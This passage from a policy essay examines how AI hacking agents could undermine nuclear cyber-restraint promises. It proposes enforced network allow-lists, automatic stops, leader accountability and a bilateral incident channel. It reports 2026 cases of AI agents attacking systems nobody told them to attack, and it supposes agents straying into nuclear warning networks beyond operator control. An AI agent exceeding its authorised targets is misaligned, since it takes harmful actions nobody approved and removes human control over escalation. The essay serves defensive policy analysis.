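All four promises depend on a government knowing what its hackers are doing. In the 2026 cases that AISI and other organisations disclosed, AI agents attacked real systems that nobody had told them to attack. If an agent on an ordinary spying mission did the same in a nuclear command network, its government could break a promise without anyone deciding to.

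Approval rules are especially vulnerable to this problem because they work only if someone chooses the target before the operation begins. An agent could stray from a defence contractor's network into a missile-warning centre within minutes, before any official had seen a report. To prevent this, leaders would have to approve the agent's limits as well as its mission, and engineers would have to build in technical controls to enforce those limits instead of relying on written instructions. For example, they could restrict the agent to a fixed list of networks and make it stop if it reached any other. But the list could still include systems whose nuclear role the planners didn't know about.

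The arrangement in which a state asks an intruder to leave would also be harder to carry out with AI agents. Human hackers can usually stop when their superiors tell them to, but an AI agent inside an isolated network might have no contact with its operators. They would have to build in a time limit or other automatic stop before sending it.

Perkovich and colleagues suggested in 2021 that leaders should be accountable for any attack on nuclear command by cyber operators under their control, even if they had not expressly authorised it. Applying the same rule to AI agents would give governments a strong reason to restrain them and prevent "the AI did it" from becoming a routine excuse. The rule would be harder to apply to agents that criminals or hobbyists run from downloaded models. Under an existing UN norm, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts,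 but a government may not know that such an agent exists.

If an American AI agent strayed into a Chinese warning network, Washington could use the AI incident channel announced in September to report the mistake and explain how to remove the agent before Chinese officials drew their own conclusions. But it would have to reveal an intelligence operation, and China might still suspect a cover story. The two governments could make such a message more credible by agreeing in advance on what evidence it should contain, such as the agent's instructions and a record of its actions.
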